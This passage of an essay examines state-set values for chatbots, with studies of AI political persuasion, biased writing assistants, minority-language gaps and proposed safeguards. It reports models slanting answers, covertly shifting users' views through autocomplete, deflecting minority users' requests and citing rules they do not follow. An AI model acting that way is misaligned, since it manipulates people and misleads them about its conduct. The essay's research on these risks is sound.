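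Models can be improved even for languages with few speakers. Fewer than 400,000 people speak Icelandic, but Iceland's government worked with OpenAI in 2023 to improve GPT-4's Icelandic. Communities can also do some of this work themselves, as the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media has done in New Zealand.

Government policy caused part of the scarcity. After riots in Xinjiang's capital in July 2009, the government cut the region off from most of the internet for ten months, and many Uyghur websites never returned. In 2010, courts sentenced the managers of three of these sites to between three and ten years in prison. Forums like theirs hold the everyday writing that models learn from. China's 5 percent limit on banned content can remove more of the remaining text. Children who learn mostly in Mandarin will also write less Tibetan as adults.

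Wang and colleagues see no clear sign of investment in minority-language technology in China. That seems right for the popular commercial models they tested, but not for the state, which has paid for the laboratory at Minzu University, translation software for seven minority languages and the project in Lhasa. Much of this money comes from institutions that also care about "stability". More public money would therefore probably help the mother get a readable letter in Tibetan before it helped her get one that criticizes the school policy.

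## Experiments on the people who use the models

An audit only records what a model wrote, so it can't show whether readers believed a slanted answer, forgot it or noticed the slant. Researchers have to run experiments on users to learn whether such answers change what people believe, how they write and what they dare to ask. They have run most of these experiments in democracies, with models that don't follow state-defined values.

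### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with one of 19 models, and rated it again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue for. After conversations averaging nine minutes, participants were 9.4 points closer to that side than a control group. Those who had disagreed at the start moved by 15.2 points.

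A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained, so a shift of 9.4 points would shrink to between 3.4 and 3.9 points. That is a lasting change of opinion for some people, but it is far from showing that a minority gives up its culture. No chatbot study of this kind has followed people for anywhere near the 18 months that Chen and Yang followed their students.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, while tailoring the argument to the person added less than 1 point in total. More claims also brought more errors. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. But the errors don't seem to explain the persuasion, since a model the researchers told to invent facts did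 no better. A model could therefore persuade someone with true facts that all favor one side, and a model that learned about Tibet mostly from official text has many such facts.

A government wouldn't need a leading model to change people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-weight Llama model and trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would persuade a person most. Using the second model to choose the replies raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched an older version of GPT-4o.

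For a paper in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the leading candidates in real election campaigns. More than 2,300 Americans took part, and their preferences moved by roughly two to four points out of 100, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was not a huge effect but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads. The effects were larger among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*.

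The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A retired farmer who asks a chatbot about his pension doesn't expect that. He might be easier to influence because he isn't on his guard, or harder because nobody is paying him to read a long political argument.

Models can also be more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave elite debaters, four of them world champions, three weeks' notice, paid preparation and cash bonuses. The models still shifted people's views 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The advantage disappeared only when the researchers both coached the debaters and limited the model to about 50 words per message at human typing speed. A government that pays people to post online could therefore replace them with models that are cheaper and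 more persuasive.

The models had a clear advantage over humans in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. But the participants discussed British policies with models that no state had trained to defend a doctrine, so these subgroups can't represent Tibetan or Kurdish speakers.

A model's influence isn't always harmful. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports an experiment with 4,088 Americans in which researchers encouraged people to treat a model as a discussion partner. The six models included DeepSeek V3.1. People's views tended to move in the same direction as those of citizens who had debated the same proposals in deliberative polls, where participants hear evidence and discuss it with one another. An ordinary conversation with a model can apparently inform people in much the same way. This may not hold for topics on which a state has dictated the model's answer.

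### Warnings and national labels

People might resist a state's model if they know where it comes from. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested this with 403 American adults, who debated a chatbot for three rounds. Some read that a Chinese company had developed it and others that an American company had, but GPT-4o wrote all the replies. Before the debate, people trusted the "Chinese" chatbot less as a partner, yet it changed their minds about as much as the "American" one. The topics were government surveillance and the effects of social media. Neither is about China, so participants may have seen no reason to suspect an ulterior motive behind a Chinese model's arguments.

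A warning worked better when it told people that the model was biased against their party. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that the model's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message reduced persuasion by 28 percent, and the share of people who reversed their view fell from 34 to 22 percent. Participants who read the warning also wrote more and argued back more. Because ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists, the warning made people less likely to correct their misconceptions.

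*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation also helps.

These results suggest that a Tibetan who already sees a state-approved model as hostile might resist it, much as the American partisans did. A Han Chinese reader in Shanghai has less reason to be suspicious. Such a model could therefore change what the majority thinks of Tibetans more than Tibetans' own views, though no experiment has tested this.

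### The missing experiment

The best test would randomly assign people to use either a model with a state-defined target or the same model without it, then ask both groups about their views weeks later. Published studies cover only parts of this test. *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* describes an experiment in which 813 people talked with a chatbot based on DeepSeek, but the subject was genetically modified food in China. *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which Chinese government chatbots made people more willing to take part in public affairs online. That willingness could help a mother with a complaint about a school, but it is little evidence of whether the chatbots changed anyone's politics.

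Research on Chinese state television offers a partial substitute. According to *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), earlier experiments found that watching the broadcaster CGTN changed attitudes toward China, but the people it persuaded most were the least likely to watch it by choice. A chatbot may avoid this limit because people open it for homework or recipes and see the official account only when a question touches on politics. DeepSeek claims more than 600 million users, according to *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a report by the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF). Few state broadcasters can count on that many people coming to them for something other than politics.

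### A small shift in a close vote

Suppose a country holds a referendum on public money for schools in a regional language. Ten million people vote, and without chatbots the proposal would pass by 5,030,000 votes to 4,970,000. In the month before the vote, 40 percent of voters ask the same model about it, and the model's answers lean against the proposal.

| Step | People |
|---|---|
| Voters | 10,000,000 |
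| Ask the model (40%) | 4,000,000 |
| Switch from yes to no, after subtracting switches the other way (3%) | 120,000 |
| Still intend to vote no on the day (one third) | 40,000 |

The proposal now fails by 20,000 votes, although 99.6 percent of voters voted as they would have anyway. Speakers of the regional language can lose even if none of them use the model, because it can change how other people vote. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, makes a similar point in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, saying that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election.

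The result depends on several assumptions. The experiments mostly measure movement along a scale, which doesn't translate directly into votes, so the 3 percent is a guess. The decay to one third comes from studies in which the model openly argued for a side. The calculation also assumes that all four million people get the same slant and that nothing they hear from newspapers, neighbors or rival models counters it. If half of them used a model with the opposite slant, the two effects would cancel out. If the proposal had led by 52 to 48 percent, the same 40,000 switches would have changed the margin but not the outcome.

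### Writing with a model

People also use models to write, and an assistant that completes their sentences can influence them without presenting an argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that favored one answer, and it affected the opinions they expressed both in their posts and in a survey afterward.

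*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with 2,582 people, on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Those who wrote with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the roughly 30 percent of participants in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. Most participants thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced.

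Warnings didn't help here, whether people saw them before or after writing. DiGiuseppe and Robison's result may differ because people can argue with a chatbot but not with grey text that finishes their sentences. If the mother drafts her own petition in a word processor that keeps suggesting "while upholding national unity", she may end up asking for less than she intended. But the researchers measured only short-term effects, so they don't know whether the influence of such suggestions would build up over months or whether people would learn to ignore them.

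### Indian and American writers

A model can also change how people write about themselves even if nobody has given it a political line. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English, one each about a favorite food, a public figure and a festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half got suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

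The suggestions made the two groups' texts more alike. The average similarity in meaning between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The Indians' writing moved toward the Americans' usual style more than the Americans' writing moved toward theirs. The Indians also relied more on the model, which supplied about half of their text and 42 percent of the Americans'.

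The researchers then trained a program to guess whether an Indian or an American had written a text. For the emails, which rarely mention anything openly cultural, its accuracy fell from 83 percent without suggestions to 60 percent with them. Since 36 of the 65 people who got suggestions were Indian, a program that always guessed "Indian" would have been right 55 percent of the time. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the suggestions reduced grammatical errors by similar amounts in both groups.

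For example, one participant who wrote about Diwali without help mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who accepted suggestions, wrote instead about family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", which would describe Christmas equally well.

The evidence that the model changed people's actual preferences is weak. Three of the 36 Indians who wrote with suggestions named sushi as their favorite food, compared with none of the 24 who wrote without them. If the suggestions had no effect, the three people who named sushi would all be in the larger group by chance about one time in five. The result on similarity is also less certain than its tiny p-value suggests, because the test treated 6,960 pairs of texts from only 118 people as independent.

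This is some of the best evidence for the argument that a country needs models of its own, because GPT-4o, an American company's product, moved Indians' writing toward American style with no state involved. But a national model trained on the capital's newspapers might move a Tibetan or Tatar writer toward the capital's style in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test this. Indians are not a minority in India, and the participants were fluent enough in English to work on an international website.

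Such effects could spread widely. Hundreds of millions of people now draft or refine text with AI, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026).

### What people stop looking up

People who think someone is watching may avoid a subject altogether, which researchers call a chilling effect. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor, that revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects*, compared visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorist groups and their methods before and after these reports. Visits fell by nearly 30 percent, according to Citizen Lab (2016), the research center where Penney was a fellow. They fell further for the topics that survey respondents considered most sensitive. Reading an encyclopedia article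 about terrorism is legal, and most of these readers presumably had ordinary reasons, such as schoolwork or the news.

Google searches for sensitive terms fell less, dropping 5 percent in an earlier study, according to The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds*. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that searches returned to normal after a few months, whereas Penney also found a change in the long-term trend. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, so a comparison over time can't prove that fear of surveillance caused the whole decline.

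An experiment can rule out the news as a cause. Festic, Büchi and colleagues ran one with a representative sample and concluded that the sense of being tracked causes people to censor themselves. Women, older people and people with less education felt less comfortable overall, but the researchers found no evidence that the chilling effect differed between social groups. This doesn't settle whether it differs for minorities whom the police already watch, because the study took place in a democracy, where few people expect the police to visit them over something they typed.

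There is less evidence for chatbots. In a survey by DuckDuckGo, which markets itself on privacy and so has an interest in the result, a third of AI users said they tell chatbots things they keep from other people. Tech Policy Press' *The Risks of the Observer Effect from Being Watched by AI* argues that this openness is fragile and that users may speak differently once they believe someone is recording them. Researchers could measure this by telling a random half of users that the provider keeps their chats and may report them, then comparing what the two groups ask.

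In China such a notice would be true. A Tibetan-speaking mother who knows this might never ask about the school petition, so an audit would have no refusal or deflection to count. A model could therefore pass every test of openness even when the people with the most questions don't ask them.

### Whom people want to set the values

Surveys tend to ask whom people trust to regulate AI, not who should write a model's values. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively. In the median country 55 percent did, but the figure ranged from 22 percent in Greece to 89 percent in India. State choice therefore has public support in some places, but people who trust a government to prevent fraud or dangerous products don't necessarily want it to decide what a chatbot says about history.

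National averages can also hide the views of minorities. Suppose 89 percent of a country's people trust the government, but only 30 percent do in a group that makes up 5 percent of the population. Trust among everyone else would be about 92 percent, close to the national average. A typical poll of 1,000 people would include about 50 members of the group, too few for a precise estimate, and it would probably reach even fewer if the interviewers didn't speak their language.

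The PRISM project, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries to talk with 21 models and rate the answers. Which models ranked highest depended partly on whose ratings the researchers counted. But participants talked with the models in English, so even this unusually broad sample left out people who write only Tibetan or speak only a regional language.

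## Safeguards and the evidence for each

Even where most people trust their government to set a model's values, minorities and dissenters need protection that doesn't depend on majority opinion. International law already offers some. Other proposed safeguards rely on companies, courts, new training methods or models that the state doesn't control, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### What human rights law requires

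The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, binds more than 170 states. Article 19 protects the right to express opinions and to seek and receive information, which covers much of what people do with a chatbot. A government may restrict expression only under strict conditions, which are set out in *General comment No. 34* (2011), an interpretation by the UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the treaty.

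A public law must define any restriction on expression clearly enough for people to know what it forbids. The restriction must serve one of a few listed purposes, such as national security, public order or the rights of others. It must also be necessary and proportionate, so the government has to choose the least intrusive measure that works and show a direct link between the expression and the threat.

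China's ban on content that undermines "national unity" would probably fail the first condition, because the rules don't define the term. An automatic filter also has trouble meeting the last condition. To block the mother's petition for schooling in her region's language, a government would have to show how her petition endangers public order, but a filter that blocks a whole category of requests in advance does so without any assessment of the individual petition. A filter against bomb-making instructions is much easier to justify, because the instructions are dangerous whoever asks for them.

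The Committee has applied these conditions to similar disputes. It found that South Korea could not invoke national security against a statement supporting a strike, a finding that would help the accountant who opposes a pension reform. It also holds that limits meant to protect morals may not rest on a single tradition, and a test of "traditional values" is hard to reconcile with that rule.

In 1993 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Quebec's ban on English on outdoor commercial signs violated article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, because the province could protect French in other ways. Later that year, Quebec allowed other languages on the signs alongside French. The Committee's finding can't account for the whole change, since Canada's Supreme Court had ruled against the ban in 1988 and the constitutional override that kept it in force was about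 to expire.

Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires governments to let members of ethnic, religious and linguistic minorities enjoy their culture, practice their religion and use their language with others in their group. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 23* (1994), a government can't escape this duty by deciding that it has no minorities, and it may have to take active steps to protect a minority's language. That could support a claim for public money to collect text in a regional language, though applying the article to AI models would be new.

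A case from Namibia is closer to that of the retired farmer with the pension form. The government had told civil servants not to answer letters or phone calls in Afrikaans, even when they could. In 2000 a divided Committee found this discriminatory under the covenant's guarantee of equality. A pension office whose chatbot can write the farmer's language, but has instructions not to, would be doing much the same.

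Few minorities have won such cases. Carnegie Council's *The UN Human Rights Committee's Decisions* (2005) reports that the Committee had rejected nearly every such complaint or declared it inadmissible, although its 1994 comment had raised minorities' hopes. The Committee can't force a state to act on its findings, and people can complain only if their state has accepted the procedure. China signed the covenant in 1998 but never ratified it. Vietnam joined in 1982 but still imprisons bloggers for what they write.

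Europe has a separate treaty, the European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages, which took effect in 1998. States that ratify it promise to support these languages in schools, courts, public offices and the media, and independent experts visit to check whether they do. The charter addresses neglect more than censorship, so a model that wrote excellent Frisian but refused to criticize the Dutch government would not obviously breach it.

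The charter has also stopped spreading, according to the Council of Europe's *Application of the European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages (2023-2024)* (2025). Twenty-five states have ratified it. Eight more have signed but not ratified it, including France, whose Constitutional Council found parts of the charter unconstitutional in 1999. The experts repeat many of their recommendations from one review to the next, and governments send their reports late and often fail to consult the speakers. In 2024, however, the Netherlands extended protection for Papiamentu, a Caribbean language, and Czechia accepted stronger duties toward German in eight districts.

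On AI, the experts have only given non-binding advice. The Council of Europe's *Promotion of regional or minority languages through artificial intelligence* (2022) urges states to include regional languages in AI research and to work with speakers on applications.

### Publishing the target and consulting minorities

People need to be able to read an alignment target to challenge it, and publishing it also makes changes visible. This safeguard depends on the cooperation of whoever writes the target. Because OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, an outsider could compare two versions line by line and notice that the newer one puts more weight on obeying applicable laws. China publishes its national standard for generative AI, but not the keyword lists and test questions that companies write to meet it. A Tibetan parent can therefore find out that national unity matters, but not whether "Tibetan-language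 school" is on a company's keyword list.

Ball and Hackemann want developers to release their policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. They point out that the European Union's AI Act already makes providers disclose training methods and data to the authorities. Disclosure to the authorities helps little if they wrote the restriction. A model may also behave differently from how its developer has publicly said it should, as OpenAI admits its own models do, so someone still has to test it.

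Consultation comes earlier, while a rule can still change. Under article 27, a government should consult a minority before making decisions that could seriously harm its culture or way of life. In a 2009 case from Peru, where a state water project had dried out the pastures of Aymara herders, the Committee found that consultation was not enough and that the community's free, prior and informed consent was necessary. But the herders had lost their livelihood, and a government would argue that a chatbot's rules do far less damage.

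Governments can also consult people and then ignore them, which a veto would prevent. North Macedonia has had such a veto since 2001 for laws on language, education and culture. These laws need a majority among the members of parliament from minority communities as well as in parliament as a whole. Most of those members are ethnic Albanians, so the rule protects Turks and Roma much less. Its record is weak evidence of how a veto would work for an AI model, whose rules change far more often than laws do.

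A veto also preserves whatever rule is already in force. It could stop a new ban on discussing school languages, but it couldn't make a model help the mother if the model already deflects her request. The people who hold the veto might use it against members of their own group, for instance to block advice for gay teenagers as foreign to the community's culture. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by limiting the veto to proposals that would restrict what a model does, so that the group's leaders couldn't use it to impose limits of their own.

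### Audits, courts and notices to users

An independent audit can reveal undocumented restrictions. Ball and Hackemann call for standard tests that work without the provider's cooperation, because the provider may be beyond the law's reach or the state itself may be the problem. Most audits of Chinese models already work this way. The tests would also need to cover more countries, since existing tests mostly concern Chinese censorship or left-right politics in a single country.

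The best evidence that an audit can change a product comes from face analysis software. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that three companies' programs often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women. In a follow-up, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three had cut their error rates for this group by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not covered had error rates of 23 and 31 percent for the same group.

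But those companies wanted their software to be accurate. A company that deflects questions to keep its license is doing what its regulator wants, and a foreign audit that exposes the deflection might serve as proof of compliance.

Courts can order a change that a company or ministry won't make, but they are slow. Turkey blocked Wikipedia in April 2017, and the country's Constitutional Court did not rule against the block until December 2019. That block was obvious to everybody in Turkey, whereas a person whose request a chatbot deflects may not realize that anything went wrong and has no written decision to appeal.

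Lawmakers could base rules for chatbots run by public offices on the rules for access to government information. The UN Human Rights Committee says authorities should give reasons for refusing a request for information, and that people should be able to appeal a refusal or a failure to respond. A law could treat a chatbot's deflection as a failure to respond. Such rules would be harder to apply to private companies. In the United States, as Ball and Hackemann note, the First Amendment may protect a company that slants its own model.

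The Oversight Board wants AI companies to act without waiting for a court. It says they should disclose how they respond to government requests at every stage from training to release, and publish a policy for demands that conflict with human rights law. They should also tell users when a law, a company policy, a formal request or informal pressure has affected an answer, and name the country and the restriction. Organizations that build on their models should get similar information.

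Social media offers some evidence that notices are practical. The Board recommended that Meta tell users when it removes a post because of a government request. Meta did so in 2024 and published evidence that the notices reached people.

A company can record when it removes a post or when a filter replaces a model's answer. It has no such event to record when state media in the training data has made a model's answers more favorable to a government. It also can't rely on a model's explanation of its answers, since the Board found that models cited rules they didn't follow. The notice would have to come from the filter or from a list of restrictions that the company knows it has added. A government can also forbid the notice, or make its request by phone so that there is no written record.

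Notices might still change what people do. China's open block of Instagram led millions of users to look for a way around it, but it is uncertain whether a line of small print under a chatbot's reply would have a similar effect.

### Training a model to represent several views

Pluralistic alignment tries to solve the problem by making the model itself represent several value systems instead of one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three forms. One of them, Overton pluralism, is named after the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable.

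| Form | What the model does | If someone asks whether local schools should teach in the regional language |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | covers every reasonable view in its answer | presents the parents' case, the ministry's case and the case for using both languages |
| Steerable | adopts a perspective on request | argues as a parent who wants the regional language |
| Distributional | gives each view as often as people hold it | sides with the ministry in 80 of 100 conversations if 80 percent of people do |

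The steerable form would help the mother most, because a petition has to argue for one side, but the Overton form would be more useful to a neighbor who has never heard the parents' reasons.

Most models leave out more views than they cover. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues asked 1,208 Americans to write down their views on disputed questions, rate how well eight models' answers represented those views, and vote on one another's statements. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and counted a group's view as covered if its members felt mostly represented. On average, the models covered 35 to 41 percent of the views. Almost a third of the views were not covered by any of the eight models.

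The scoring method determines how much minority views count. On gun control, the researchers found six views. An answer that covered only the most popular one, held by 61 percent, and another held by 5 percent would score two out of six, or 33 percent. If the score weights each view by its number of supporters, the same answer gets 66 percent, even though it omits four views. A developer who wants a high weighted score has little reason to include a view that 2 percent of people hold.

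Covering several views doesn't seem to annoy users much. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 divisive issues. Answers with a short paragraph for each side got almost equal approval from both sides, differing by less than 5 percent on average. Their approval was, on average, less than 10 percent below that of answers that took only the rater's side. A company could therefore present both sides without losing many customers.

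However, the study divided people into two sides on each issue, so it can't show how a small group with a third position would react. It also tested answers to questions, so its findings may not apply to writing tasks like the mother's petition, where a paragraph defending the ministry would not help her.

Training can make a model cover more views. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model for matching the perspectives on a reference list and for not repeating itself. With only an instruction to give several perspectives, the model scored 27 out of 100 on coverage. After the training, it scored 47 without that instruction.

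An AI model wrote the perspectives on the list, and people then reviewed them. A state could use the same method with a list of approved perspectives. The state's model would offer five opinions on every question but leave out every view the state rejects, and it would score highly if the testers used the same list.

Researchers have improved the other forms too. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) tested a method that draws on several personas, using Llama 2, an old model. The method was 38 percent accurate on steerable tasks, compared with 34 percent for an earlier method that combines models trained for different communities. It also reduced the mismatch with the distribution of human opinions by about a third.

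A better average score doesn't show that minorities benefit. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed 70 works and found only four that met its criteria for testing Overton pluralism against real people's views. None of the four reported results separately by country or social group.

Wu and Bodhwani use a hypothetical example to show how an accurate overall prediction can hide errors about each group. In one group 80 percent of people choose option A, and in another group of the same size 20 percent do. A model that swaps the two figures is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group, but its overall prediction of 50 percent is correct. Wu and Bodhwani also warn that a model told to answer as a member of a group may change its answer a great deal and produce only a stereotype. Testers need to compare its answers with those of real members.

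A user's own opinions can also narrow the range of views a model presents. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with claims from real online discussions and found that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed a belief. A man who says he supports the ministry might therefore hear less about why parents object.

All three forms depend on someone deciding which views count. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* acknowledges that the Overton window is hard to define and that a poor definition can give a fringe claim the same standing as a well-supported one. The problem is more serious where the government punishes some opinions. People there may hide their views from pollsters, and even a model that matched the polls exactly would then reproduce answers shaped by fear.

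### Test questions from minorities

China's standard already requires must-answer questions about ethnic groups, but companies write the questions themselves and can limit them to festivals and food. The safeguard would be stronger if members of each minority wrote the questions and each minority's set had its own pass mark. The questions should include requests for practical help, such as drafting a complaint to a school.

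Each set would also need more than the standard's minimum of 20 questions. With only 20, a model that fails to help with one request in ten could pass by chance if the pass mark allowed failures on 5 percent of the questions.

| Questions in the set | Failures allowed | Chance that this model passes anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 39% |
| 100 | 5 | 6% |

Indirect evidence suggests that test questions written by minority authors would reveal problems that others miss. On CMiLBench, models did worse on knowledge questions from minority sources than on questions translated from Chinese. But a company could train its model on any question it has seen, so the authors would have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. Writing the questions could also put the authors in danger. In a country that imprisons people for complaining about schools, a list of questions about school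 complaints could be used as evidence against whoever wrote it.

Audits also need to count deflections as refusals. The Oversight Board did this by defining refusal separately for each kind of request, so that a "satirical" poem without any criticism counted as a refusal. Its staff labeled 1,090 replies by hand and used them to build automatic classifiers, which agreed with human reviewers 97 percent of the time. The Board could then score more than 13,000 replies without labeling each one by hand.

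The Board worked only in English, though, and this method would be harder to use in small languages because AI graders read them less well. Even in Chinese, a major language, counting deflections nearly doubled the gap between requests about China and requests about foreign democracies in Liu and colleagues' tests.

A large company could easily afford human graders for an audit, but a volunteer group could not. An audit might send 200 requests five times each in every language. If two people each spent two minutes on every reply, grading would take about 67 hours per language, or roughly 1,330 hours for 20 languages. A company might respond to such an audit by no longer listing a language as supported. Regulators could prevent this by testing every language in which the model actually replies.

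### Models outside the state's control

Ball and Hackemann doubt that any single model can be neutral. They would rely on a variety of models, as readers do with newspapers, and want to prevent monopolies. Variety helps people who write in English, since the Oversight Board found two models that wrote every flyer and poem it requested. It helps less in small languages. The best Tibetan in CMiLBench came from an American model that Google doesn't offer in China, and people whose language no model writes well have no better model to switch to.

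Open-weight models let outsiders remove a restriction without the original developer's consent. Perplexity's retraining of DeepSeek-R1 worked in English but left most of the model's answers in Chinese unchanged. Companies tend to fix models in the languages their customers use, so a Uyghur version would probably depend on Uyghur speakers with money and computers. Anyone who retrains a model can also add their own bias.

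Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has shown that a community can build its own speech recognition. In 2018 it held a competition in which about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to develop a system that, by its own figures, transcribes Māori with 92 percent accuracy. It kept control of the data and licenses it only for uses that benefit Māori. Such terms could keep a language's recordings out of surveillance software, at least where courts enforce licenses.

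A chatbot can help draft a petition, which speech recognition can't do, but training a good one takes far more text and money than training a speech recognizer. Te Hiku Media also had help from the state. Māori is an official language of New Zealand, and in 2019 the government granted the broadcaster's language project about NZ$13 million over seven years. In Xinjiang, by contrast, courts imprisoned the managers of Uyghur websites that could have supplied the text for a similar project.

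### The same petition in two countries

The outcome of the mother's petition depends heavily on the country. In the first case, she lives in a democracy with independent courts, and the government requires chatbots in public offices to "support national cohesion". In the second, her government licenses every public chatbot, as China's does.

| Safeguard | Democracy with courts | State that licenses models |
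|---|---|---|
| Articles 19 and 27 | courts can apply them or similar national rights | little force at home; useful to critics abroad |
| Published target | the law can require it | general rules only |
| Consultation or veto | possible, but a majority may be able to repeal it | officials choose whom to consult |
| Independent audit | yes | mostly from abroad |
| Appeal to a court | slow | dangerous on political subjects |
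| Notices to users | the law can require them | unlikely for the state's own restrictions |
| Pluralistic alignment | yes, if developers choose it | only among approved views |
| Questions written by minorities | yes | only on harmless subjects |
| Another model | yes | approved models, or foreign ones through a VPN |
| Retrained open-weight model | yes | in private, at some risk |
| Community-run technology | yes, if someone pays | only while officials tolerate it |

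In the democracy, the public office's chatbot deflects her request, so she switches to a commercial model and gets a draft a few minutes later. A parents' group can then use the published rule to sue. It may win two years later, and a win would help people who use only the public chatbot.

Democracy doesn't guarantee this outcome. British schools worked under Section 28 for up to 15 years, and a permanent minority can lose every vote on whether to keep a veto or pay for better models. Courts are better at stopping a government from restricting speech than at making it spend money, so the farmer may wait longer for a model that writes his language well than the mother waits for a ruling.

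In the licensing state, the mother could still cite the state's own rules against discrimination and excessive refusals, but these rules don't require a company to give her a draft. Going to court could be much worse than getting no answer, as it was for Tashi Wangchuk, the imprisoned Tibetan shopkeeper. Her best chance is a foreign model, or an uncensored open-weight model that a friend already has on a computer. Using either takes technical skill and could get her into trouble, and the model would have to write decent Tibetan.

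### When the state refuses

In a licensing state, courts, vetoes and treaties depend on the government's consent, so they fail where people need them most. They are still useful because governments change. Ball and Hackemann cite Freedom House's finding that internet freedom has declined worldwide for 15 years in a row, including in half of the countries it once rated as free. A veto or a disclosure law is much easier to pass before a government wants to restrict models than afterward, and a later government can repeal it only in public.

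Researchers abroad can audit a model without its government's permission, and developers there can retrain it if the company has published its weights. Researchers who keep dated records of the model's answers can later show when a restriction appeared.

Democracies also have some influence over companies from licensing states, because those companies want foreign customers. ASPI found Chinese restrictions in AI services that Alibaba and Zhipu sold through Singapore. Any country where these companies do business could require them to tell users about restrictions imposed by another government. The same law could cover an American company that deflects questions about Thailand's king.

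These measures mostly help people outside the licensing state. The mother's sister in Brisbane would learn why a chatbot had refused her flyer and could choose a different chatbot. She could also write the petition herself and send it home. But the mother would still have to collect the signatures in Tibet, where officials could treat the petition as separatism no matter who wrote it.
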